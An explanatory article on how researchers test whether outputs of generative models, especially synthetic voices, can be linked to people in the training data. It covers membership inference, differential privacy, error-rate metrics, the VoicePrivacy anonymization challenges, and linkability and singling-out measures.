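# Testing Whether Generative Model Outputs Can Be Linked to People in the Training Data

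## What does it mean for an output to carry a person from the training data?

A generator is a model that learns from examples to produce new speech, images, text or records. Many of the examples are data about real people, such as voice recordings, photographs of faces, and hospital or bank records. Developers often say that the outputs can no longer be linked to any of these people, and researchers in speech technology, face recognition and data privacy have built ways to test these claims.

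In an invented case, a company pays 1,000 speakers to record 300 sentences each, deletes their names, and trains a voice model on the 300,000 recordings. It then sells a catalogue of new synthetic voices and says they belong to nobody. One of the speakers, who also hosts a podcast, hears an advertisement in one of these voices and thinks the voice sounds like hers. The speakers are the model's contributors, the people whose data trained it, and the question is whether the advertisement carries one of them.

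### Four questions inside one complaint

The podcaster may mean that someone could trace the advertisement back to her. In such a linkage attack, the attacker compares the output with recordings of known people, called enrollment data, and names the closest match. Her podcast episodes could serve as enrollment data, and the attacker needs no access to the model or the company's files. Testers often report linkability, the share of attempts in which the attacker picks the right person out of N candidates. Guessing succeeds 1 time in N, so a linkability of 5% is no better than chance with 20 candidates but 500 times better with 10,000.

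She may simply mean that the company used her recordings. Deciding whether a given person or record was in the training data is called membership inference, and sometimes membership is itself sensitive. In *SoK*, a systematic survey of privacy attacks, Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022) give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infectious disease. Anyone who learns that a patient's record was in the training set learns that the patient was infected. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) defines the attack as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a new one from the same source, and the attacker has to say which it was. The attacker may do better than guessing because training lowers a model's error on the examples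 it was trained on, so an unusually low error on an example suggests that it was in the training set.

Her complaint could also be that the model has copied a recording. Carlini and colleagues call recovering individual training examples extraction, and Salem and colleagues call it reconstruction. With speech, the copy could be a whole sentence with her pauses and intonation, or only the words in somebody else's voice. Copying only the words would matter a great deal if the recordings were medical consultations instead of scripted sentences.

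Or she may have found out that customers can upload a clip of her podcast and generate speech in her voice. Current text-to-speech models can do this for almost anyone. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a model as a function of two inputs, the text to speak and a short reference recording. Its output matches the voice in the recording without any further training on that speaker. The company's model would imitate someone who wasn't in its training data in the same way, so a convincing imitation is weak evidence that the person's recordings were in that data, though it may be a serious problem for other reasons.

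The answers to these questions can differ for the same model and the same person. A catalogue voice may sound like the podcaster while speaking a sentence she never recorded, which is linkage without copying. Conversely, the model may reproduce her recorded sentences slightly more faithfully than a stranger's even though no catalogue voice resembles her, and that may be enough to infer membership. Salem and colleagues considered five goals an attacker can have against training data, including membership inference and reconstruction, and worked out for every ordered pair whether protection against one guarantees protection against the other. It does for some pairs and provably doesn't for others. Tracing an output back to a person is not among the five, so a company that has tested only for membership inference can't use their results to draw conclusions about linkage.

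### One recording or one person

"Was she in the data?" is also ambiguous because the podcaster contributed 300 recordings, and the question could be about one of them or any of them. Salem and colleagues distinguish the membership of a record from the membership of a subject, who may have contributed several records, and Cai and colleagues apply this distinction to speech. In their record-level attack, the attacker has an exact recording, such as a leaked voice message, with its transcript and tests whether that recording was in the training set. In their speaker-level attack, the attacker has a few clips of a person, perhaps none of them from the training set, and tests whether the set included any of that person's recordings.

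The choice of unit makes a large numerical difference. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit, set by a number epsilon (ε), on how much one unit of data can change what a model outputs. In its basic form, if two datasets are "neighbors", training on one instead of the other changes the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε. The guarantee therefore depends on which datasets count as neighbors. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines two options. Under *event-level privacy*, neighboring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row. Under *bounded differential privacy*, two databases are neighbors if changing one person's data turns one into the other.

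Suppose the company guarantees ε = 1 for each recording. The factor is then e, about 2.7, which is a meaningful limit. But the factors multiply across recordings, so the company could truthfully advertise ε = 1 even though the guarantee allows a factor of e^300 for a podcaster with 300 recordings, which is no meaningful limit.

### Three routes into an output

*Speaker Generation* (Stanton, Shannon and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to create voices meant to belong to no one. The model learns a list of numbers, typically 64, 128 or 256 of them, that captures how each training speaker sounds. The developers fit a probability distribution to these lists and draw new lists from it, each of which produces a voice. They intend the voices to be typical of human speakers without matching any individual. This is a sensible design, and probably close to what a company has in mind when it says that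 its voices belong to nobody. But the distribution describes real speakers, and no step in the sampling prevents a draw from landing very close to one of them, so developers need to measure whether that happens.

A person can also enter an output through conditioning, the extra input that steers a generator toward a particular result. In *TTSonic* (2026), a speech system, the user can type a description of a voice instead of supplying a reference recording, and a separate module turns the description into the numbers that the system would otherwise compute from the recording. That module learned from recorded speech how to connect descriptions with voices, so its training data contains speakers too. In *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026) describe the same issue in generated faces. A face generator may train on one collection of photographs while the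 identities that steer it come from a face recognition model trained on another. They call it training-data leakage when people come through the generator's own examples, and identity-space leakage when people come through the steering signal. An auditor who compares outputs only with the generator's training set would miss identity-space leakage.

A user can also supply a reference recording. Technically this is conditioning too, but the developer may never have held any data about the person in the recording. One model can serve all of these purposes. *VoiceDesigner* (Hai, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that can create a voice from a written description, clone a voice from a recording, or edit a recorded voice on instruction, for example to make the speaker sound happy. Someone who hears only the finished audio can't tell which mode produced it.

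One route can also lead to another. To get more varied training speech, Hai and colleagues generated part of it with voice-cloning and voice-conversion models. They discarded any generated clip that scored below 0.6 for similarity to the speaker it was supposed to copy, so the clips they kept were the ones that sounded like their source. Training on synthetic voices is therefore less reassuring than it seems, since a synthetic voice can still resemble the real speaker it was copied from.

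### Deleted names and uncopied files

The company in the example has two natural defenses: it deleted the names, and its model contains no audio files.

Deleting the names still leaves other information that can identify a person. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a speech recording can reveal the speaker's identity, age, gender, health, personality, ethnic and geographical origin, and social and economic status. Anyone with a few podcast episodes featuring the speaker can try to match the voice to the name that the company deleted. Some attackers don't need the name. Singling out means isolating exactly one person's record or speech, whether or not anyone knows who the person is, and someone who gathers everything one unnamed speaker said may learn a lot from it.

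A model can produce a recognizable voice without storing any audio. The podcaster never spoke the sentence in the advertisement, so nobody copied a recording of it, but a listener or a piece of software may still recognize her. Tomashenko and colleagues help run a series of voice anonymization contests that test whether a disguised voice can be linked to its speaker. Entrants replace a speaker's voice with that of a pseudo-speaker, which may be an artificial voice belonging to no real person, and a simulated attacker tries to identify the original speaker. The law has its own standard for what counts as "anonymous."

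### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

"It sounds like her" is too vague to test, so researchers use a recognizer, a model that estimates whether two recordings or images are of the same person. Phones unlock in a similar way. In NIST's *A Tale of Two Errors*, the fingerprint researcher Greg Fiumara explains that a phone first turns its owner's finger or face into a mathematical template. At each later attempt to unlock it, the phone makes a new template, computes a score for how similar the two are, and unlocks if the score exceeds a threshold.

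For voices and faces the template is usually an embedding, a list of numbers that the recognizer computes for a recording or image. Researchers compare two embeddings a and b by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, divided by the product of their lengths as vectors. It depends only on the angle between them, and is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. An attacker with several recordings of the same person can average the recordings' embeddings before comparing, as Tomashenko and colleagues do.

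A recognizer with a threshold can accept samples from two different people as one person, a false match, or reject two samples from the same person, a missed match. The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that it wrongly accepts. Raising the threshold lowers this rate but causes more missed matches. For unlocking a phone, Fiumara suggests that a reasonable balance might be one false match in 10,000 attempts and one missed match in 100,000. NIST's *False Match Rate (FMR)* definition covers only "zero-effort" impostors, people who make no attempt to pass for somebody else. A rate measured on them shows how often strangers happen to resemble each other, so it is a baseline for judging a generator's voices, not a measurement of those voices.

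A small example with invented scores shows how the two errors trade off. In ten comparisons both recordings come from the same person, and in ten they come from different people:

- Same person: 0.91, 0.86, 0.82, 0.78, 0.74, 0.69, 0.63, 0.58, 0.47, 0.35
- Different people: 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.38, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.16, 0.09, 0.03

| Threshold | False matches | Missed matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
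| 0.40 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| 0.60 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| 0.70 | 0 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

At a threshold of 0.50, two pairs from different people are wrongly accepted as matches (0.61 and 0.52) and two pairs from the same person are wrongly rejected (0.47 and 0.35). Both error rates are 20%, and this shared value is called the equal error rate (EER). A phone maker wants the EER near zero, while someone trying to disguise a voice wants it near 50%, where the recognizer does no better than chance.

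To compute the EER, the tester must know whether each pair of voices comes from the same person. When someone disguises an existing recording, the tester knows who spoke. But a catalogue voice drawn from a distribution has no original speaker to look up, so no pair can be labelled "same person". The tester can still check whether catalogue voices score higher against the contributors than against a control group of comparable people who were not in the training data.

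The same twenty numbers can serve as scores from a membership inference attack, with the upper row for ten people who were in the training data and the lower row for ten who were not. The AUC is the probability that the attack scores a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. There are 100 pairs of a member and a non-member. The seven highest-scoring members score above all ten non-members, the member at 0.58 above nine, the one at 0.47 above eight and the one at 0.35 above six. The member scores higher in 93 of the 100 pairs, so the AUC is 0.93.

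An AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones so lax that no sensible accuser would use them. Carlini and colleagues use two hypothetical attacks to argue against such averages. Attack A identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while Attack B is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same average accuracy. Attack B is practically useless, but Attack A is a serious threat to one person in a thousand, which for the company means one of its speakers.

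They propose measuring the true positive rate (TPR), the share of members the attack finds, at a low false positive rate (FPR), the share of non-members it wrongly identifies as members. A common version is TPR at 1% FPR, but Carlini and colleagues prefer a limit of 0.1% or less. Ten non-members are far too few for either, because a single false positive already makes the FPR 10%. With the invented scores, a tester can say only that the attack finds seven of ten members with no false positives. Observing an FPR of 1% takes at least 100 non-members, and a stable estimate takes many more.

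Brümmer, Ferrer and Swart (2021) point out in *Out of a hundred trials* that the number of mistakes to expect depends on P, the prior probability that the two recordings really come from the same person, as well as on the error rate. For a perfectly calibrated recognizer, the overall error rate is at most the smallest of the EER, P and 1 − P. If only one pair in 1,000 is a true match, a program that always answers "different people" is wrong just 0.1% of the time without using the recordings at all. A search through many people can produce false matches despite a low false match rate. Suppose the podcaster's lawyer compares the advertisement with all 1,000 contributors, at a threshold with a false match rate of 0.1%. On average one contributor will match even if the voice resembles nobody in particular, and that one may be the podcaster. Her match starts to count as evidence if the advertisement's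 voice matches clearly fewer people in a group of 1,000 who never recorded anything for the company.

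## How do speaker anonymization benchmarks test whether a voice can be linked to its owner?

Speech researchers have worked on a question closely related to the podcaster's since 2020, when a group of them formed the VoicePrivacy initiative. Every two years it runs the VoicePrivacy Challenge, a contest for anonymization systems, which are programs that turn a recording into the same sentence in another voice. A call center, for example, might use one to let an outside company analyze what its customers say and how angry they sound without learning who they are. All entrants use the same test data and scoring scripts.

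### From a recording to a score

Tomashenko and colleagues describe the protocol as a game between a user and an attacker. The user runs each utterance (a short stretch of speech, often a sentence) through the anonymization system and shares only the result, which the contest calls a trial utterance. The result must be audio, not just a transcript. It must keep the words and the speaker's emotion but sound like a different person, called the pseudo-speaker.

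The system must choose the pseudo-speaker separately for every utterance, by the same procedure each time and without knowing who is speaking. A system that chooses at random draws again for each utterance, so two sentences from one caller normally come out in different voices. Entrants may also give everyone the same pseudo-speaker. *LiveAnon* (2026), a system for live speech, does this with a three-second clip of a single speaker. Under either design, a shared voice doesn't show that two sentences came from the same caller. If each caller had a personal pseudo-voice, as in the 2020 and 2022 contests, an attacker who identified one of a caller's sentences would have identified them all.

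The attacker suspects that a certain person made the call and has some recordings of that person as enrollment data. The attacker also has a copy of the anonymization system and uses it to disguise the enrollment recordings, because a disguised voice and a natural one differ in ways unrelated to who is speaking. The attacker also disguises a large public collection of speech and trains a recognizer on the result. In the 2024 contest, the collection was 104,014 utterances from the LibriSpeech corpus, by 921 people reading audiobooks. The attacker knows who read each one, so the recognizer can learn which traces of a speaker survive the disguise. The attacker doesn't know the random numbers the system drew for the user's utterances.

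The final test in 2024 used 1,496 trial utterances by 40 speakers and enrollment recordings of 29 of them. Each trial pairs one disguised utterance with one enrolled speaker. The utterance came from that speaker in 997 pairs and from someone else in 20,653. The recognizer averages the embeddings of the speaker's disguised enrollment recordings and compares the result with the embedding of the trial utterance by cosine similarity. The organizers use all these scores to compute the equal error rate (EER), which is near 50% if the attacker can only guess and was 4.59% for undisguised speech.

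### What the attacker knows

The first contest, reported in *The VoicePrivacy 2020 Challenge* (2021), used three attackers. An *ignorant* attacker doesn't realize that the user's voice is disguised, and compares it with ordinary recordings using a recognizer trained on ordinary speech. A *lazy-informed* attacker knows which system was used and disguises the enrollment recordings with it, but still uses the ordinary recognizer. A *semi-informed* attacker does the same but retrains the recognizer on disguised speech.

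Results can depend heavily on how the attacker was trained. In *DAST*, Arefeen, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a recognizer in stages and tested it after each one against several anonymization systems, including one called B5. After training on ordinary speech only, which amounts to a lazy-informed attack, the recognizer had an EER of 48.86% against B5, so B5 looked almost perfect. After further training on disguised speech, including B5's own output, the EER fell to 19.22%. Both tests used the same disguised recordings, so the drop came from the attacker's additional training.

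A system gets credit only for what it achieves against the strongest attacker, because a real attacker can choose the best available method. The attacker may also wait for a better one, since the user can't take back a released recording. *The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of privacy as the lowest equal error rate (EER) among all attackers. Any EER measured in a contest is an upper limit, since another attacker may fail less often. The 2022 and 2024 contests scored only the semi-informed attacker. The 2026 organizers still collect lazy-informed results but don't rank systems by them.

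### What a disguise costs

A system could easily protect privacy by turning every call into silence, which would leave the attacker with an EER of 50%, but such a system would be useless. The organizers therefore report two numbers besides the EER, both from recognition software trained on ordinary speech.

The word error rate (WER) measures how well anonymization preserves the words. It is the number of words that a speech recognition program gets wrong, misses or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. To test whether emotion is also preserved, a second program labels clips as neutral, sad, angry or happy. The unweighted average recall (UAR) is the share of clips it labels correctly for each emotion, averaged over the four so that common emotions don't dominate. Random guessing would give 25%. On undisguised speech in 2024, the WER was 1.85% and the UAR was 71.1%.

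The contest ranks systems separately by WER and by UAR within each of four privacy categories, which require minimum EERs of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A hospital or a call center can then see what WER and UAR it would have to accept for a given level of privacy.

The organizers also publish baseline systems, which show several ways of building a disguise:

- B2 uses no machine learning. It shifts the resonances of the voice by a random amount.
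- B3 reduces the speech to a sequence of speech sounds with their pitch, loudness and duration, randomly changes the pitch and loudness of each sound, and synthesizes the sentence again with an invented speaker embedding.
- B4 turns the content into a string of discrete codes, and a language model for audio speaks it in a voice picked at random from a pool.
- B5 forces the content through a small set of codes, to squeeze out traces of the speaker, and combines it with the original pitch and the voice of a known speaker.

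T8-1, built at Johns Hopkins University, had the best privacy of the 2024 entries. It transcribes the speech and has a text-to-speech program read the transcript aloud, so only the words are kept. Its EER was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and its WER was a respectable 3.75%. But its UAR fell to 30.6%, not far above guessing, and the emotion program recognized almost none of the sad clips. Another entry, T9, replaced the voice but added features of the original emotion back in. Its UAR was 61% and its WER was even better at 2.37%, but its EER was lower, at 34.5%.

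This trade-off is hard to avoid because people express emotion with pitch, rhythm and loudness, which are also personal habits. A system that preserves them so the emotion program can recognize emotion also exposes them to the attacker. The utility numbers have weaknesses too. Tomashenko and colleagues point out that the WER doesn't always agree with what human listeners find intelligible, which Panariello, Tomashenko and colleagues (2024) found in their analysis of the 2022 contest, *The VoicePrivacy 2022 challenge*. The emotion test also uses a different set of recordings, by ten actors, which is too small for testing privacy.

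### The contest from 2020 to 2026

The 2020 contest asked entrants to hide the speaker while keeping the words intelligible and the speech natural. In 2022 the speech also had to keep its intonation, and the organizers introduced the privacy categories. In 2024 the speech had to keep its emotion instead of its intonation, and entrants had to choose a pseudo-speaker anew for every utterance. Thirteen teams submitted 36 systems. Six reached the top category, an EER of at least 40%, but Tomashenko and colleagues judged that two of the six had broken the rules.

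One of these two, T10-2, shows a weak spot in the procedure. The organizers trained the attacker's recognizer, but on disguised speech that each team supplied. T10-2's team did not disguise this training speech in the same random way as the test speech. Tomashenko and colleagues note that an attacker trained on such data may be weaker, which makes the system look more private than it is. There is no reason to suspect bad intentions, but anyone who tests their own system faces the same problem, because preparing the attacker carelessly improves the system's privacy score.

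### The First Attacker Challenge

After the 2024 contest, the organizers kept the anonymization systems unchanged and invited teams to build better attackers. The seven targets were B3, B4, B5 and four entries that had reached the top category (T8-5, T10-2, T12-5 and T25-1). For each system, teams received the disguised trial utterances, the original and disguised versions of the enrollment recordings and training speech, a written description, and the software where it was available.

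*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) reports that 41 teams registered and 11 submitted results. The best attackers cut the equal error rate (EER) by 7 to 18 percentage points compared with the attacker of the 2024 contest, a relative reduction of 25 to 44%. All four systems in the top category dropped out of it.

The winners did this mostly by starting from a better recognizer. The 2024 attacker was trained only on speech from the 921 audiobook readers. The team with the best result on six of the seven systems took a recognizer that others had trained to tell speakers apart and adapted it to the disguised speech by adjusting a small set of added parameters. The winner on T8-5 trained on a mixture of datasets, then trained a separate scoring step on disguised speech. Others used features from large speech models, or stretched and masked parts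 of the training audio so that the recognizer wouldn't depend on any single cue. These are standard techniques that a competent attacker could have used in 2024.

Published accounts differ on how far the protection fell. The contest's report says the best systems still gave "moderate protection", with EERs above 25%. The later overview of the 2024 contest gives the four former top systems EERs of 20% or more in its discussion, but below 20% in its conclusions. The figure of 20% or more fits the contest results listed by Arefeen and colleagues, in which the overall winner's EER was 22.46% against T10-2 and higher against the other three systems.

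The conclusions would have been more accurate a year later. Arefeen and colleagues trained their recognizer in three stages. The first used over a million ordinary utterances by 5,944 speakers. The second used 2.6 million utterances from eight voice-conversion systems, with the original speaker as the correct answer. Voice conversion, like most anonymization, makes one person sound like another, but it is usually used for other purposes. The third stage used output from the system under attack. None of the eight voice-conversion systems was among the seven systems attacked.

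The full attacker had the lowest equal error rate (EER) on all seven systems. The EER for T10-2 fell from 40.36% in the 2024 contest to 7.04%, and the EER for T12-5 fell from 42.75% to 18.89%. When the last stage used a tenth of the target system's training speech, the attacker still beat all earlier attackers on six of the seven systems, so an attacker doesn't need to process much speech to adapt.

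The result after two stages is perhaps more worrying, because the recognizer had not yet trained on output from any of the seven systems and still did better against each of them than the 2024 attacker, which had trained on that output. For T10-2 the EER was already down to 8.30%, probably because some of the voice-conversion systems resembled it. So the label "semi-informed" describes what an attacker has access to but is a poor guide to how good the attacker is. Keeping an anonymization system secret also helps less than a developer might hope, although the enrollment recordings in this experiment had still gone through the target system.

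A better attacker can change how systems rank as well as their EERs. Among the seven systems, T12-5 had the highest EER under the 2024 attacker and T10-2 had the fourth highest. Under the new attacker, T8-5 has the highest, at 25.92%, and T10-2 has the lowest. Someone who chose T10-2 because it had the contest's best combination of privacy and emotion preservation would therefore have had the least protection of the seven.

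All these attacks use the voice, but the words can also give a speaker away, and an anonymization system has to preserve them. *VoxATtack* (2025) added the text of the utterances to a standard recognizer, and the attack improved. In the comparison by Arefeen and colleagues, it beat the overall winner of the Attacker Challenge on four of the seven systems. It also trained on all seven systems at once, so the text may not account for all of the improvement. The test data probably help such an attack too, because the speakers are reading audiobooks, and two clips from the same reader may share a book's characters and style. Two phone calls would not share these, but callers have favorite phrases and mention their own street and job, which changing the voice does not hide.

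### The 2026 baselines

The fourth contest began in March 2026, with results due on 30 June and a workshop alongside the Interspeech conference in Sydney. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan*, by Miao, Tomashenko and colleagues, gave results for the organizers' own baselines before any team had entered. The organizers had replaced the old attacker with one based on work by Arefeen and colleagues. The new attacker trains on roughly 9,000 hours of voice-converted speech and then on disguised speech from the system under test.

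The table shows what this did to the baselines. All figures are EERs in percent, so lower means easier to link.

| System | 2024 contest | Attacker Challenge winner | Arefeen and colleagues | 2026 contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised speech | 4.59 | – | – | 3.91 |
| B2 | 4.52 | – | – | 4.71 |
| B3 | 27.32 | 20.51 | 15.67 | 16.85 |
| B4 | 30.27 | 19.56 | 13.81 | 14.33 |
| B5 | 34.34 | 25.51 | 19.22 | 21.28 |

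B2 gives almost no protection in either contest, although it raises the WER more than fivefold. For the other three systems, the EER has fallen by 10 to 16 points in two years, although the systems haven't changed. B4 now looks less safe than B3, though it used to look safer.

The trials also changed between 2024 and 2026, so the difference in results can't all be attributed to the attacker. In 2024 the organizers compared women only with women and men only with men, and averaged the two EERs. In 2026 they added pairs of a woman and a man, since an attacker can't know whether the disguise has changed the speaker's gender. This roughly doubled the number of different-speaker pairs, from 20,653 to 40,807, while the number of same-speaker pairs stayed at 997. The extra pairs should lower the error rate on ordinary speech, where men and women are easy to tell apart, but on disguised speech the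 effect depends on how much information about the speaker's gender remains. The organizers also now compute one EER over all pairs, with the same threshold for everybody.

The two middle columns help separate the two changes because they come from better attackers on the old trials. Against B5, Arefeen and colleagues' attacker already had an EER of 19.22% on same-gender pairs, slightly lower than the 21.28% in the 2026 contest. B3 and B4 show the same pattern. This suggests that the better attacker accounts for most of the fall in EER, and that the new trials and small differences in training changed it by only a point or two. It isn't proof, because the two attackers are closely related but not identical. *LiveAnon* reports results under both protocols separately and warns that the two sets of EERs are not directly comparable.

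The 2026 contest also has a second track, in which one system must disguise speech in French, Spanish, English and German. The organizers tested three new baselines for it, BM1 to BM3. Unexpectedly, speech disguised by BM1 was easier to link to its speaker than undisguised speech in all four languages, with an average EER of 2.37% compared with 5.54%.

Miao and colleagues do not explain this result, but two explanations are plausible. First, the attacker trains on BM1's output in each language. If the recognizer that scored the undisguised speech had no comparable training, the comparison favors the attacker on BM1, and the 5.54% overstates how hard it is to recognize an undisguised speaker. Second, BM1 resembles an older baseline, B1, which picked pseudo-speakers from among the voices least like the original. If BM1 does the same, two sentences by the same person would get pseudo-voices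 from the same part of the pool, and a retrained recognizer could learn to infer the original voice from the new one. In either case, a recognizer can still identify the speaker from an output that sounds like somebody else to a human listener.

BM2 and BM3 show that timing, pitch and loudness can also identify a speaker. Both systems transcribe the speech and synthesize it again in a new voice. BM2 keeps the original timing and an altered version of the original pitch and loudness, while BM3 generates all three from the text. Their average EERs are 11.81% and 40.54%, so discarding the original timing, pitch and loudness made speakers much harder to link, even though BM2 had already replaced the voice and altered the pitch and loudness. Like T8-1, BM3 gained privacy but lost the speaker's emotion, with a UAR of 24.84%, which is chance level. Its WER was also 21.97%, against 5.71% for undisguised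 speech.

BM3's EER is 46 to 47% in French, Spanish and German but only 22.69% in English, a difference its average hides. The attacker's voice-converted training speech was made from LibriSpeech, which is English, so the attacker may be better at English. If so, the French, Spanish and German figures reflect the attacker's training more than BM3 itself, and a better-trained attacker may lower them.

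### From disguised voices to generated ones

Much of this also applies to the company with the synthetic voice catalogue. Its claim that its voices belong to nobody can't be tested until it specifies who is trying to link them to a person and what that attacker has to work with. An attacker may have only the finished advertisement, the ability to generate any number of sentences in the same voice, or the model itself. The VoicePrivacy contest defines the attacker in advance, and its history gives good reason to assume a capable one.

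In the contest, the enrollment recordings and the trial utterances are different sentences, so an attack can't succeed by spotting a copied recording. An auditor of the voice catalogue would likewise want recordings of the contributors that the company never trained on. These are easy to find for the podcaster, but for contributors who have never spoken in public, the auditor would have to set some recordings aside before training.

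The most valuable lesson is to retrain the recognizer on the system's own output. A recognizer trained only on natural speech may miss traces of a contributor that survive in synthetic speech, so a low similarity score from it is weak evidence of safety. For a model in voice-cloning mode, an auditor can copy the semi-informed attacker by feeding in clips of known people and training the recognizer on the results.

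This test doesn't work for a voice that the model has invented, because the voice wasn't made from an input recording. The attacker can anonymize 104,014 audiobook sentences and know who spoke each one, but an invented voice in a catalogue has no speaker label. An auditor could train a similar generator on people whose recordings they hold, but this is expensive and still doesn't show which person, if any, a particular new voice came from.

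The Attacker Challenge also understates the risk of linking a generator's voice to a person in one respect. Attackers had to score each disguised utterance on its own, and each utterance normally had a new pseudo-speaker. A catalogue voice stays the same across advertisements, so an attacker can collect hundreds of sentences in it and average their embeddings, which should give a much more stable estimate of the voice than a single sentence would.

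Scoring is the part of these benchmarks that is hardest to apply to generated voices. The organizers know who spoke each anonymized utterance, so they can mark 997 pairs as correct matches and count how many the attacker misses. A newly generated voice has no source speaker, so an auditor can't compute an EER for it and has to rely on a control group. That group should be as large as the group of contributors, because a larger group is more likely to contain a similar voice by chance.

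## Why can a good average score leave some people exposed?

Two systems with the same equal error rate (EER) can spread risk very differently, because the EER condenses thousands of comparisons into one number. Suppose a call center disguises its callers' voices, and the disguise works perfectly for two thirds of them, so a recognizer scores their recordings just as it scores recordings of strangers. For the other third the disguise fails completely, and their recordings always score higher than any stranger's. This system has an EER of 40%, enough for the top privacy category of the VoicePrivacy Challenge. At the threshold where the recognizer wrongly accepts 40% of strangers, it misses 60% of the protected callers and none of the exposed ones, which is 40% of all callers. If a share f of callers is fully exposed and everyone else is perfectly protected, the EER is (1 − f)/(2 − f). With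 one caller in twenty exposed, it is 48.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The contest's organizers know about the problem. Tomashenko and colleagues write that the EER doesn't reflect the legal criteria for anonymous data, and they cite evidence that it understates the remaining risk. But the 2026 contest still measures privacy by the EER alone, according to the evaluation plan by Miao and colleagues.

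### Finding one person among many

*Legally validated evaluation framework for voice anonymization* (Vauquier, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) turns linkability and singling out, two of the criteria that European regulators use, into measurements for speech. The French data protection authority, CNIL, formally validated the framework.

To measure linkability, the tester gives the attacker enrollment recordings of N people, one of whom is the speaker of some disguised speech. Let tᵢ be the embedding of person i's disguised speech, eⱼ the embedding of person j's enrollment recordings, and s the cosine similarity. The attack on person i succeeds if

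s(tᵢ, eᵢ) > s(tᵢ, eⱼ) for every j ≠ i

so the right person must be the closest match among all N, and linkability is the share of tests in which this happens.

To single someone out, the attacker starts from one person's enrollment embedding and sets a similarity threshold that, on average, one of the N people in the disguised dataset will exceed. The attack succeeds if exactly one person exceeds it, whether or not that is the person in the enrollment recordings. By luck alone, it succeeds about 37% of the time, because if each person exceeds the threshold with probability 1/N, the probability that exactly one does is (1 − 1/N)^(N−1), which approaches 1/e as N grows. The attacker can do better if a person's disguised voice is so consistent that the threshold picks out the same person again in new recordings.

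Both measurements also depend on L, the number of utterances per speaker whose embeddings the attacker averages.

Vauquier and colleagues tested B1, an older VoicePrivacy baseline, on Common Voice, a public collection of speech recorded by volunteers, with 4,949 test speakers and up to 22,024 candidates. With a single utterance and 20 candidates, the strongest attacker, equivalent to the contest's semi-informed one, had a linkability of 77%. With 10,000 candidates, linkability fell to 21%, but the attacker's advantage over guessing grew from about 15 times to about 2,100 times. With 30 utterances per person, linkability was up to 96% and singling out up to 99%.

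Meanwhile the EER hardly moved, staying at roughly 10 to 20%. It is calculated from pairs of recordings, and adding candidates doesn't change how often a random pair of strangers gets a high score. Adding candidates does affect linkability, because each one is another stranger who could get the highest score. A tester who reports only the EER therefore leaves out the number of candidates and the amount of speech, both of which matter a great deal to an attacker.

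Linkability is also limited as a measure because the test always includes the right person among the N candidates, while a real attacker may not know whether that person is there. Choosing the closest match also always identifies someone, even if that person is the wrong one.

### What thirty sentences add

A small model shows why the amount of speech matters so much. Assume that the scores of same-speaker pairs and of different-speaker pairs both follow bell curves of equal width, and that the centers of the curves lie d standard deviations apart. The best compromise threshold is halfway between them, so

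EER = Φ(−d/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An EER of 38% corresponds to d ≈ 0.61, so the two curves overlap almost completely. If the attacker averages n independent scores, the centers stay where they are and the width of each curve shrinks by √n, so d grows by √n. The last column gives the linkability that follows from the same model with 1,000 candidates, where guessing gives 0.1%.

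| Independent utterances | Separation d | EER | Linkability, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 38% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 1.06 | 30% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 1.93 | 17% | 11% |
| 30 | 3.35 | 5% | 54% |

A disguise that looks strong for one sentence could fail for half of all speakers once an attacker has thirty sentences. Small changes in a low equal error rate (EER) can also hide large changes in risk. In the model, if the EER falls from 10% to 5%, linkability among 1,000 candidates doubles from 26% to 52%.

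Real utterances by one person are not independent. Averaging cancels only the errors that differ from one utterance to the next, so if a disguise shifts all of a person's utterances in the same direction, it shifts the average too.

In *VoxTubeS*, Zhang, Lu and Yamagishi (2026) provide data to check this. They started from 1.29 million English utterances by 1,511 people, which others had collected from YouTube, and made seven synthetic versions that researchers can share and train on instead of the recordings. Two versions use a neural network called OHNN to turn each speaker embedding into that of a pseudo-speaker. They differ mainly in the component that produces the sound, which in the version labeled SC was also trained to keep each voice consistent. Two SALT versions blend the speech with a mixture of four or eight reference speakers. Three DAIEN-NCFG versions generate speech from a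 transcript and steer it away from the original speaker, more strongly when the number in the version's name is more negative.

The table gives the EER for single utterances, and linkability and singling out for 30 utterances from each of 1,000 speakers. The last column is the EER of a recognizer that Zhang and colleagues trained on each version and tested on ordinary speech, so a low number means the version is useful as training data. All figures are percentages.

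| Version | EER | Linkability | Singling out | EER of recognizer trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 1.49 | 100 | 100 | 4.75 |
| SALT-k4 | 26.84 | 17.5 | 66.4 | 8.86 |
| SALT-k8 | 26.08 | 13.8 | 68.4 | 9.56 |
| OHNN-HiFiGAN | 32.70 | 5.4 | 50.7 | 12.32 |
| OHNN-BigVGAN-SC | 38.02 | 2.5 | 50.7 | 12.40 |
| DAIEN-NCFG(−0.5) | 33.39 | 14.3 | 57.2 | 14.05 |
| DAIEN-NCFG(−0.75) | 39.97 | 3.8 | 43.6 | 23.70 |
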